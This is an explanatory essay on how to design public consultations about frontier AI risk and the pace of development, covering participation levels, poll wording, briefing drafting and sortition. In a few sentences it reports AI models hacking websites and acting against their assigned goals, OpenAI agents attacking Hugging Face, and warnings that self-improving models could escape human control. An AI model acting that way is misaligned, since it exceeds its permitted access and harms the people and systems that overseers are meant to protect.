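# Designing public consultations on AI risks and the pace of AI development

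## What a public consultation is, and why the pace of AI became a subject for one

A public consultation is an organised way for a body to ask people outside it for their views before it makes a decision, so that the answers can inform that decision. Governments have long consulted the public on ordinary regulation. A 1946 law obliges United States federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before the rule takes effect, and Colombia wrote mechanisms of public consultation into its constitution in 1991, as Aaronson and Moreno recount in *Lost in Translation* (2025). Consultations can also be international. The United Nations held one in 2026 for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that first met in July of that year. The convener is the body that calls a consultation, sets its question and receives its report. The mandate is whatever the convener has promised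 in advance to do with the result.

In a public consultation, the convener has a decision to make and owes participants some account of how their answers influenced it. This tie to a decision distinguishes a consultation from an opinion poll, though people often confuse the two. A pollster puts fixed questions to a sample and counts the answers, and nobody has to act on the results. Social Europe (2026) published a typical example, a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries that researchers at three universities and a Korean institute designed for their own purposes. In every country, most respondents wanted an independent body to oversee generative AI, with support ranging from about 60 per cent in South Korea and Italy to over 80 per cent in the United Kingdom. The techniques overlap, and a consultation can include a survey.

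A public consultation differs from a negotiation between states, in which diplomats acting on instructions bargain over a text that commits their governments, as they did for *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It also differs from an expert panel, such as the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which consists of specialists who assess what is true or likely rather than what anyone wants. In a referendum, the whole electorate may vote and the vote normally settles the matter, whereas a consultation leaves the decision with whoever already held it.

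### How much the convener promises

Consultations differ a good deal in what they offer participants. The usual scale for this is the Spectrum of Public Participation, which the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) publishes for practitioners. The Spectrum orders participation into five levels by how much influence the public has on the decision, and attaches a promise to each level (IAP2, 2022).

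| Level | What the convener is trying to do | What the convener promises the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give people balanced information about the problem and the possible solutions | To keep them informed |
| Consult | Obtain feedback on an analysis, on options or on a decision | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout, so that officials understand and consider their concerns | To let those concerns shape the options themselves, and to report the influence of the input |
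| Collaborate | Share each part of the decision, including the choice of the preferred solution | To build the public's advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Hand over the final decision | To implement what the public decides |

In the second row, "consult" already includes a duty to report back, so a convener who collects comments but never reports back has broken the promise, even if officials read every comment with care. The version that the government of South Australia distributes adds that the convener will seek feedback on drafts and proposals, according to IAP2.

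IAP2's Australasian branch calls different levels of the scale legitimate depending on the goals, the time frame, the resources and how much people care about the decision, so a higher level is not necessarily better. International bodies can rarely offer the top level. The UN, for example, cannot promise to implement what a group of citizens decides about frontier AI, because it does not control the companies or the states where they operate.

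Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* warns that the Spectrum shows participation only at its best and has no place for insincere exercises or broken promises. IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* records that Canadian practitioners wanted stronger promises to the public and questioned the words "consult" and "empower". The first criticism matters more for AI. Aaronson and Moreno applied the Spectrum to calls for comment on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States and concluded that officials in none of the three countries had established a working feedback loop. Those governments asked for comments but omitted the reporting back that the table includes in consultation.

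### Frontier AI and its pace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier AI one year may not the next. The Bletchley Declaration, signed by governments, states that developers of systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" have a particularly strong responsibility for safety.

The pace of development is how fast companies train and release more capable frontier systems, and it includes any pause, waiting period or limit. It is hard to define precisely because companies build these systems in stages, and any stage could be slowed on its own. The first is pre-training, a long computation in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Further training and testing follow. The company's own staff then start to use the model, often to help build the next one, and at some point customers get access to it.

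The proposals of late 2026 differ in what they would slow or limit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new advanced model to help build successors, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help produce more capable ones, which then help produce the next. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wants a ceiling on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, and the ceiling would rise as safety methods improve. Someone who says that AI should slow down might mean any of these measures or none of them.

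Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. METR, an independent group that measures what AI systems can do, found that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and cited AI assistance in development as one cause, according to Business Standard.

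### How pace became a public question in 2026

Campaigners had asked for a slowdown for years. In 2026 people inside the industry joined them, starting with an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July. In September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers should deliberately pace frontier AI through outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between the companies, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches at the UN General Assembly that month, up from close to 50 the year before. He attributed the concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them.

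On 23 November the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states there to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and support for countries that lack the means to apply them. It concerns pace only indirectly, but Guterres linked the two by saying that AI models must not evolve faster than the capacity to control their safety, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic announced its delay and its waiting period, and Amodei proposed a law that would let regulators block training or deployment.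 OpenAI published its case for capability limits the same day.

None of this commits states to anything. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Gill said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of pledges from Washington or Beijing.

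Washington and Beijing both oppose slowing down, and each government suspects that a slowdown would serve the other. Social Europe reports that President Donald Trump rejected new AI guardrails because, he said, they would benefit China, and that Chinese officials described Amodei's September proposal as an American-led effort to contain China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Some in the industry also object to slowing down, though not necessarily for the same reasons. AFP names Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among those who want to press ahead. Even Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

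Anyone planning a consultation starts from an awkward position, because the governments with the most influence over the pace of frontier AI have not asked the public about it, and the bodies most willing to ask have little power over that pace.

### Why ask the public, and why not

One reason for consulting is to get better information. Aaronson and Moreno point out that officials who deal with AI tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed it or invested in it, and who often have a direct interest in how the law treats it. Other people know things that these advisers do not. Before Bridgetown, the UN's scientific panel drew attention to tests in local languages, because models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. People who speak those languages are likely to meet the failures first. On pace, the useful knowledge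 is probably more practical, such as how quickly a school system, a bank regulator or a labour market can absorb a new generation of models. The survey in Social Europe suggests that the public cares a lot about such things. Support for strict regulation of workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit and lowest when new jobs appeared alongside the losses, a concern that the companies' proposals on control and alignment barely address. That finding came from a poll, however, so the case for consulting as a source of information has to rest on the reasons, local detail and unanticipated points that a poll cannot collect.

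The argument from legitimacy is that people are owed a part in decisions that affect them, even if they add nothing new. One of IAP2's core values, reproduced in the State of Oregon's *Spectrum of Public Participation*, is that those affected by a decision have a right to be involved in it. Barbados, for example, is exposed to frontier AI without producing any, and its prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained at the summit that small states often have no chance to share their perspective on rules that affect them. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. But asking people for their views does not produce legitimacy by itself. Aaronson and Moreno judge that the three national processes they studied are unlikely to build trust, because officials gave so little sign of listening. They infer this from how the governments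 ran the calls, not from measurements of trust before and after, but the inference seems reasonable.

Consent to risk is the most demanding of the three reasons. If frontier AI could seriously harm people who never chose to run the risk, then developers need some form of permission from those people. Altman came close to this view in a post on 30 November, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), when he wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He did not say how society would decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI's plan relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives governments no specific role. Amodei, by contrast, would leave the matter to law. Another proposal is for an assembly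 on pace. A consultation probably could not supply full consent, though, because consent includes the power to refuse, and at the "consult" level a refusal binds nobody. It can find out which risks people would accept, and on what conditions.

The main objection to consulting the public is that the matter is technical and urgent. Whether a model can safely help to train its successor depends on tests that few people can interpret, and citizens would need considerable preparation to give meaningful answers. Meanwhile, the models keep improving, and a 14-day waiting period would end before a convener had translated the question into the six official languages of the UN. Both people who fear a Chinese lead and people who fear an accident can make this argument, because a long consultation might delay safeguards as well as models.

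The technical half of the objection is the weaker one. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of how much more capable than humans a system may become before it should face restrictions, and no common method for deciding when a model may safely help to train the next. The public would therefore not be overruling a settled expert answer. Part of the question is also how much risk is worth running for how much benefit, which expertise in machine learning cannot settle. The urgency half is harder to dismiss. Guterres's timetable leaves some room, with a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, an AI summit in Switzerland in June and a G20 summit in Manchester in December. But a convener who wanted to inform the May meeting would have had about half a year from Bridgetown to do everything.

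A public consultation has five steps. First, the convener writes a question, which limits what the answers can be about. If it asks only about release dates, nobody will comment on training. Second, it decides who can take part, either by inviting particular people or by letting anyone answer. Third, it collects views through written submissions, meetings, interviews or votes, in as many languages and regions as the budget allows. Fourth, analysts turn the contributions into findings that a decision-maker can read. Any view they leave out is lost, however carefully it was collected. Finally, the convener states publicly what it accepted, what it rejected and why.

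## Turning risk and pace into questions the public can answer

A convener has to decide what kind of judgement it wants from the public before it drafts any questions. People who have never trained a model can say how much danger they would accept in return for better medicine, but most could not explain why a particular model ignored its instructions during a test.

### Four tasks, two of them for the public

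An August 2026 proposal about citizens' assemblies (groups drawn by lottery that hear evidence over several sessions and then make recommendations) divides AI governance into four tasks. Citizens would state society's values, including how much risk is worth taking and for what. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because diagnosis takes expertise, usually has to be quick, and can involve details that would help someone repeat the failure. Officials would decide how to respond to an emergency, within limits citizens had set in advance. Afterward, citizens would review whether the institutions involved had acted legitimately.

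In 2026, for example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, one of the events that, according to Social Europe, made fears of losing control of AI seem less remote. Finding out how the agents came to do it was a job for engineers, and deciding whether to shut systems down was a job for whoever was on duty. But without reading any log files, an assembly could have said beforehand whether companies may run such agents at all and whom they must tell when something goes wrong. It could also have judged afterwards whether they told the right people soon enough.

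Questions about the pace of development are harder to sort into technical questions and questions of values. The length of a waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14 days, depends on both how long testers need to find most of the dangerous faults, which is a technical matter, and how much doubt may remain when they stop, which is a matter of values. Neither the public nor the testers can set the number of days alone. A convener would do better to ask people how much doubt they would tolerate and how long a delay they would accept to reduce it, and leave testers to work out the number of days.

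The public can also help with diagnosis. People who use a model in a language it handles badly can report faults that investigators would otherwise miss, even if they cannot explain them. To review the conduct of a company or ministry, citizens need to see its records, and the UN cannot force either to hand them over. An open call, which anyone may answer, is also poorly suited to a review because its participants have not all seen the same evidence, though it can still collect views on values.

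*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) proposes a simpler division in which the public defines values and priorities, while experts work out the technical implementation and handle matters such as national security. The two schemes are alike on values but differ on emergencies, for which Rose makes no separate provision. An expert implementing a public priority during a crisis has fairly wide discretion unless somebody set limits earlier. I would count that in favour of the fourfold version, except that no international body can yet enforce such limits on a company.

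### "Should AI development slow down?"

This is a question about values, so the public ought to be able to answer it. But the wording allows two people who want opposite policies to both say yes.

A question about whether AI development should slow down does not specify which systems would slow down. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* describes AI as a varied and shifting concept, and survey language varies too. The 2023 survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used terms from "robots/AIs" to "chatbots". Answers also depend on which system the question describes. For Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), pollsters asked 2,000 American adults about two kinds of system, one as good as skilled human experts and one far better than the best of them. For the expert-level system, 56 per cent wanted no development at all or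 none until someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. For the superhuman system, the figure was 64 per cent, including 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever build it.

The length of the slowdown and the condition for ending it are missing too. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in 2025, 67 per cent of Americans favoured a pause "until stronger regulations are in place", 16 per cent opposed it and 17 per cent were unsure. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about an immediate pause until safety is proven, and just under two-thirds supported it. A parliament could end the first pause by voting for stronger regulations, even if the models stayed as risky as before. The second might never end, because developers and regulators have no agreed standard of proof. The two pauses drew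 nearly equal support, which suggests that many respondents were reacting more to the word "pause" than to the condition.

Someone would also have to enforce a slowdown. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, American voters divided almost evenly over who should oversee AI: 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. *AI anxiety* (Combs, 2025) reports that people across 25 countries tended to trust their own country most to make the rules, which is a problem for a measure that would have to work across borders.

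Finally, other countries may not follow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down without stopping, and that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views are consistent if, for example, respondents assume that China would slow down too, but a yes-or-no question can't show whether they do.

A convener could replace the single question with six. In a short introduction, the convener would explain that the questions concern only the most capable models, which a few companies build, and that a "wait" is a period during which the law bars a company from taking the next step with such a model.

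1. A company trains a new model, tests it, lets its own staff use it to help build the next one, and then releases it to customers. Before which of these steps, if any, should the company have to wait? (Choose any number of steps, "none", "nobody should build such models" or "not sure".)
2. What should end the wait: a fixed date, a report from outside testers that the model meets a published safety standard, a new law, or something else?
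3. Suppose that a wait gave testers time to find dangerous faults, but delayed new medical treatments and cheaper services by the same amount. What is the longest wait you would accept: none, two weeks, three months, a year, or as long as the testers need?
4. Who should check that companies keep to the wait: the companies themselves, national regulators, an international body or independent scientists?
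5. Suppose that one country with leading AI companies imposed a wait. Should it keep the wait, shorten it or drop it if the other such countries (a) did the same and let inspectors check, (b) promised to do the same but refused inspection, or (c) did nothing?
6. Which harm, if any, would be serious enough on its own to justify a wait? (Choose from a list, add your own, or answer "none".)

The trade-off in the third question needs a real drawback on each side, which pollsters often fail to provide. In a 2025 poll reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77 per cent preferred companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 per cent preferred rapid progress despite errors, but few people are likely to choose errors. Think Digital Partners' *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI driven job disruption* (2026) reports that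 about two-thirds of British respondents backed tighter regulation even if it slowed innovation. That question does include a drawback, but slower innovation is not a loss to anyone in particular, and people can more easily imagine the loss from a delayed treatment.

The fifth question names no countries because naming China changes how Americans answer, and because the question must also make sense in countries such as Barbados. Its three cases matter to officials because a convener who reported just that the public wanted a slowdown would mislead the governments that have to negotiate one if most people would keep a wait in place only with inspections.

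Six questions take longer to answer than one and produce no headline percentage. Asking them also assumes that a compulsory wait is reasonable to discuss, so the option "none" and the option for people who want such models never to exist have to be as easy to find as the others.

### How far wording moves the answers

The question about pace, in its plainest form, gets steady results in the United States. An Associated Press-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a similar 63 per cent for "too quickly", but only 19 per cent for "about the right pace" and 2 per cent for "too slowly", with 16 per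 cent "not sure". Other things may have changed in the eight months between the polls, but the comparison suggests that without a "not sure" option, some undecided people are counted as content with the present pace. The highest figure for "too fast" was 71 per cent, in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

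Two Fox News polls taken six weeks apart suggest that age differences can depend on whether a question asks about the development of AI or its use. The first, in December 2025, offered voters a choice between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, and support was higher among voters under 30 than among those over 65. The second, in January, asked whether the *use* of AI in the country was moving too quickly. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that six in ten said yes, but this time the over-65s were the more worried group. Each poll had only about 1,000 respondents, so the age groups were small and the reversal may be partly due to chance. It could also be that older voters dislike having AI around them and younger ones dislike a race to build it. A convener who treats "use"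 and "development" as interchangeable could therefore misjudge which generation is more worried.

Mentioning China changes some people's answers, though not a majority's. America's New Majority Project asked the same question before and after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 per cent, while 50 per cent still preferred limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of American voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead.

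Some changes of wording make almost no difference. In 2023 YouGov asked three groups of respondents about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The pause was supported by 58 per cent of those given no background, 61 per cent of those who read the case for it, and 60 per cent of those who read both sides. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that American voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. The institute argues for such standards, so its choice of alternatives deserves some suspicion, but the result is consistent with the others. Wording seems to have a modest effect on whether Americans favour caution and a larger effect on how much caution they want and about what.

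Describing different consequences of AI can change people's answers more than rewording the question does. For the survey in Social Europe, researchers asked people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States how strictly governments should regulate AI that displaces workers. They described firms cutting jobs without earning more, with profits rising, or with new jobs appearing. When new jobs appeared, the preferred level of regulation fell across the political spectrum, dropping below the threshold for "moderate" regulation in every ideological group except the left, which came close to it. Higher profits reduced the preferred level by less. Ideology predicted preferences better than any other personal characteristic the researchers examined, but the situation described mattered at least as much.

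Social Europe dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 and 2025 in another. Either way, respondents were asked about workplaces, and they answered before the industry itself called for a slowdown. The size of the effect may therefore not carry over to frontier AI, but the lesson for drafting questions probably does. If a question about slowing AI doesn't say what happens to jobs, respondents will guess, and analysts will mistake differences in those guesses for differences in values.

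A conjoint experiment deals with this by varying several features at once. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulations. Each regulation favoured innovation or safety, relied on government or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one of each pair, and because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice. Respondents favoured safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, roughly four times the gap on either of the other features. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, more modest in India, and in China too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents preferred international rules in five countries, but not in the two whose agreement a slowdown would need most.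 Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. They did not ask about pace, but their method would suit it. A convener could vary the length of a wait, the condition for ending it and the conduct of other countries, and see which of these people care about. However, participants could only choose among packages written by someone else and could not propose their own.

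### Which risks belong on the agenda

Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN put written questions to the public. One academic, Bryson (2026), replied in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation* that she wanted the discussion to include "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". She argued that AI is a designed artefact and in most cases a product, so its makers owe due diligence and should face legal liability. She also wanted the UN to help negotiate treaties to share the revenue of digital services that operate across borders. Her greatest concern was the "false narrative" that AI can replace humans, together with some governments' evident devaluation of human lives.

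People who put extinction first argue that a government can compensate workers or break up a monopoly later, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. Social Europe recounts that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that models able to improve themselves could escape human control. On this view, an agenda that starts with liability and revenue leaves out the main reason for slowing down.

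Each side can find support in public opinion. In an October 2026 poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65 per cent of it eliminating many jobs and 54 per cent of it increasing inequality. Extinction came well below these at 33 per cent, which is still a remarkable share. An earlier international survey published by the UK government asked whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40 per cent in Germany to 56 per cent in South Korea, and no more than 13 per cent disagreed in any country. The two results are compatible, since a person can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it.

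Many people in Africa, India and small island states would start instead with access and development. They worry that powerful AI will reach them late, at prices they cannot pay, or in forms that work badly in their languages. Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker preference for safety in India, which is consistent with this worry, and they suggest that hopes of growth through technology may explain it. But South African respondents also preferred safety to innovation, though less strongly than British respondents, so it would be wrong to assume that poorer countries want speed. The survey also asked about innovation, which is not the same as access. The concern extends to the United States, where 51 per cent of people expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (Pew Research Center, 2026).

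A slowdown could help or hurt a country that imports its AI. It might give schools and regulators time to catch up with existing models, or it might delay better ones becoming cheap. A convener cannot find out which of these outcomes people there care about if the only risk on its list is loss of control.

The choice of harms on the agenda also affects people's answers about pace. If the agenda omits extinction and loss of control, the case for delaying the training of a model is much weaker, because job losses and unfair decisions mostly call for rules on how employers and officials use AI. Participants asked only about extinction and loss of control will weigh a catastrophe against a delay and mostly choose the delay. The fairest consultation would list all of these harms, let people add others before the list closes, and ask about pace separately for each. It would be longer, and Bryson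 would presumably object to listing extinction at all, but leaving it off would settle the dispute in her favour before anyone had answered.

### Writing the briefing, and keeping it current

Participants need some facts before they answer questions like these, and whoever writes those facts has a good deal of influence. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using reading packets like those a consultation might send out. They edited excerpts from published articles, seven or eight pages in all, into two versions, one describing AI in human terms ("how they think") and one in mechanical terms. Another group read unedited articles about catastrophic dangers. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading.

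The human-like wording had little or no effect, but the packet of articles about danger shifted people's views substantially in a single sitting. This suggests that, when drafting a briefing, checking which arguments are included and which are missing matters more than arguing over every verb. The evidence is limited because all 815 participants included in the analysis lived in the United States and had English as their main language, and only 97 of them read the danger packet. There was also no equally one-sided packet about benefits, so it is unclear whether one would have shifted views as much.

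Hou and colleagues also tested comprehension after each article and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right, which removed 85 of 900 responses. This is acceptable in research, but a convener should not exclude people for misreading a text, because they have as much right to a view as anyone else. The convener should instead run the comprehension test on a small group beforehand and rewrite whatever the group misunderstands.

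To keep a consultation balanced, a convener can give respondents a neutral summary or ask them to weigh arguments from each side. Lundgren and Tallberg placed a short account of benefits and risks before each set of choices and varied the order of the subjects. In a University of Maryland survey about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, respondents rated arguments for and against the treaty before giving a verdict. Majorities of 60 to 64 per cent found the arguments against it convincing, 74 to 81 per cent found those in favour convincing, and 74 per cent finally supported it. Such ratings are useful evidence of balance, because critics will struggle to claim that one side was a straw man when most people found both sides convincing.

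Definitions need the same care as arguments, because readers tend to take them as settled. In describing superhuman AI, the Future of Life Institute told respondents that many researchers think expert-level systems could lead to superhuman ones within months or even weeks. It also mentioned that proponents and critics disagree about whether to build such systems. Few respondents believed the forecast, but it is also disputed and so belongs among the arguments.

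One person can draft the briefing and then give it to a supporter and an opponent of a slowdown, who can each correct factual errors and rewrite the case for their own side. If they disagree about a fact, the briefing should include both versions, each attributed to whoever holds it. Someone from a country without frontier AI companies should also read it, because two Americans who disagree about a pause may share assumptions that would seem odd to a reader in Nairobi.

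The facts will also change during the consultation. A briefing on pace completed in mid-November 2026 would have been out of date by the end of the month, after the announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the convener leaves the briefing unchanged, later participants will notice that it is out of date. If the convener updates it, participants in the first and last regional rounds will have answered on different information, and apparent differences between regions may only reflect when each was consulted.

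It helps to split the briefing in two. The main text, on how companies build models and what the arguments are, stays fixed throughout. A separate dated page covers recent events, and the convener adds an item only if it could reasonably change someone's answer to a question. The same two opponents check each addition, every region receives it on the same day in its own language, and people who have already answered may revise their answers. Analysts record which version each person saw so that they can compare answers from before and after each addition. Conditional questions reduce the need for revisions. For example, someone who has said what a country should do if its rivals refuse inspection does not have to answer again when one of them refuses.

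## Choosing who takes part

Once the questions and briefing are ready, the convener has to decide who will take part. It can hold an open call, invite stakeholders (organisations such as companies, trade unions and campaign groups), or use sortition, which means choosing individuals by lottery, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. The choice affects what the convener can truthfully say about the result.

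### Open calls and invited organisations

Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN put out an open call for answers to written questions, and Bryson responded. The national requests for comment that Aaronson and Moreno studied were also open calls. An open call costs little to run and lets in people whom officials would not have thought to invite, such as a nurse who has seen a diagnostic system fail. It misses people who never hear of it, cannot write in one of its languages, have no time to respond, or doubt that anyone will read their answer.

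People who choose to answer also tend to differ from those who don't, which causes self-selection bias. Suppose one person in ten wants frontier AI halted for good, and these people are ten times as likely as everyone else to reply. They would send just over half of the answers, however many people replied. Analysts can give extra weight to age groups or countries that sent few replies, but that won't help if the most worried people in every age group and country were the most likely to reply.

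A convener who uses an open call can report which arguments people made and quote their reasons, but cannot tell what share of the public agrees with them. Even an accurate sentence such as "70 per cent of respondents wanted a slowdown" will mislead most readers.

Invited organisations usually know the subject well and can reply quickly. They are sometimes the only source on the pace of development, since only AI companies know how long their own tests take. But the invitation list reflects whom the convener already knows, and many people affected by the results belong to no organisation. A union or charity also speaks for its members only as far as it has asked them. From the responses, the convener can claim that named organisations hold certain positions and would support or resist certain measures. That is useful to a government planning a law, but it is not evidence of public opinion,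 however many organisations respond.

Stakeholders can contribute to a citizens' assembly without being members. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes assemblies that would decide how companies may use personal data. Companies could present their case to the members, though the paper notes that assemblies bar politicians and anyone with a personal or professional interest from membership. In an assembly on the pace of AI development, Anthropic, its rivals and its critics could give evidence in the same way. The paper also mentions a 2024 German citizens' panel on disinformation, whose members worked with input from thousands of people online. If an open call for comments only supplies arguments for a panel to weigh, it matters much less how many people sent each one.

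### How sortition works

A lottery needs a list to draw from, which statisticians call a sampling frame. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports that German organisers draw on municipal residents' registers, while French organisers have dialled random telephone numbers. Anyone missing from the list cannot be selected. A list of addresses leaves out people without a home, and a list of one company's chatbot users leaves out everyone who avoids the product.

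Organisers then invite a random sample from the list. Kyi and colleagues report that they typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people for a panel of 30 to 200. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers, so self-selection returns. If 20,000 people receive an invitation and 600 accept, 97 per cent of those invited are not in the final draw. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that accounts of sortition often describe its fairness as if organisers drew the panel directly from the whole population.

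The bias is probably smaller than in an open call, because the invitation reaches people who were not looking for it. Organisers also correct for the differences they can see by setting quotas, a minimum and maximum number of members from each group. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin, which might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, with 30 to 36 people with a college degree among them.

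Demographic quotas would not stop a panel on the pace of AI development from filling up with people who already worry about AI. Kyi and colleagues suggest quotas on attitudes to privacy for their data assemblies, and a convener could set similar quotas based on whether people think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew found that 63 per cent of people in the United States think it is, so about 63 in every 100 members of a panel there should hold that view. In many other countries, the convener would have to run a survey first to find the percentage.

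A panel can meet its quotas for women and for young people, yet include no young women. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that quotas for every combination of traits are impractical, because each added trait multiplies the number of combinations. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education, five regions and three attitudes to AI make 360 combinations, for a panel of perhaps 100 people.

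### The second lottery

A computer program then draws the panel from the pool, subject to the quotas. The quotas prevent it from giving every volunteer the same chance. If 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates volunteer, and the quotas call for 33 graduates and 67 non-graduates, a graduate has an 11 per cent chance of a seat and a non-graduate has a 67 per cent chance. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, note that volunteers can exploit such gaps by misreporting their traits. A quota on attitudes corrects one bias but makes this kind of cheating possible, because organisers can check a diploma or someone's age but not a claimed enthusiasm for faster AI.

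Early programs filled the quotas by rules of thumb and did not control each volunteer's chance of being selected. Widely used programs now make those chances as equal as the quotas allow. De Azevedo and Gölz object that these programs draw from only a few of the possible panels, so some pairs of volunteers may almost always serve together and others never. Many different lotteries also produce the same individual chances, and technical details of the software determine which one is used.

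De Azevedo and Gölz instead make every panel that satisfies the quotas equally likely. Their rule is easy to explain to a politician. Organisers draw the required number of names from the pool, check them against the quotas, and start again if any quota isn't met. This would take far too long in practice, so their program uses a shortcut that gives the same probabilities. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems, and the other eight had unusually many quotas. The panels tended to contain more varied combinations of traits than those from the existing programs. When the researchers left out the quotas for one category, such as age, their method was also more likely than the existing programs to meet those quotas by chance.

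The drawback is that individual volunteers' chances are less equal, though a second version of the program takes target chances as an input and makes the draw as random as they allow. For an international consultation, whether outsiders can check the draw matters more than which version organisers use. De Azevedo and Gölz show that organisers could carry out either version as a physical lottery, with the odds visible to anyone watching.

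### Alternates for people who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never attend. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates across three assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada, and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often. A panel that met every quota when it was drawn can therefore be older, richer and better educated by its first meeting.

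Organisers prepare for dropouts by choosing alternates, people on standby to fill empty seats. They have to do this before they know who will leave. Some organisers select an entire duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others use past experience to predict which groups will lose members, and recruit extra people from those groups.

Assos and colleagues propose a method that uses records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, multiplying a baseline rate by a factor for each of the member's traits. It then simulates several hundred possible sets of dropouts and searches for the group of alternates that would best restore the quotas on average. To score a panel, it divides each group's shortfall or excess by the upper limit of that group's quota and adds up the results, so a panel that meets every quota scores zero. If the quota is 10 to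 12 people under 30 and only eight turn up, that group adds 2/12, or about 0.17, to the score.

When the researchers treated their estimated dropout rates as correct, half as many alternates as panel members were enough for the method to match the score that organisers could have reached by waiting to see who left and then choosing replacements from the whole pool. A duplicate panel requires twice as many alternates.

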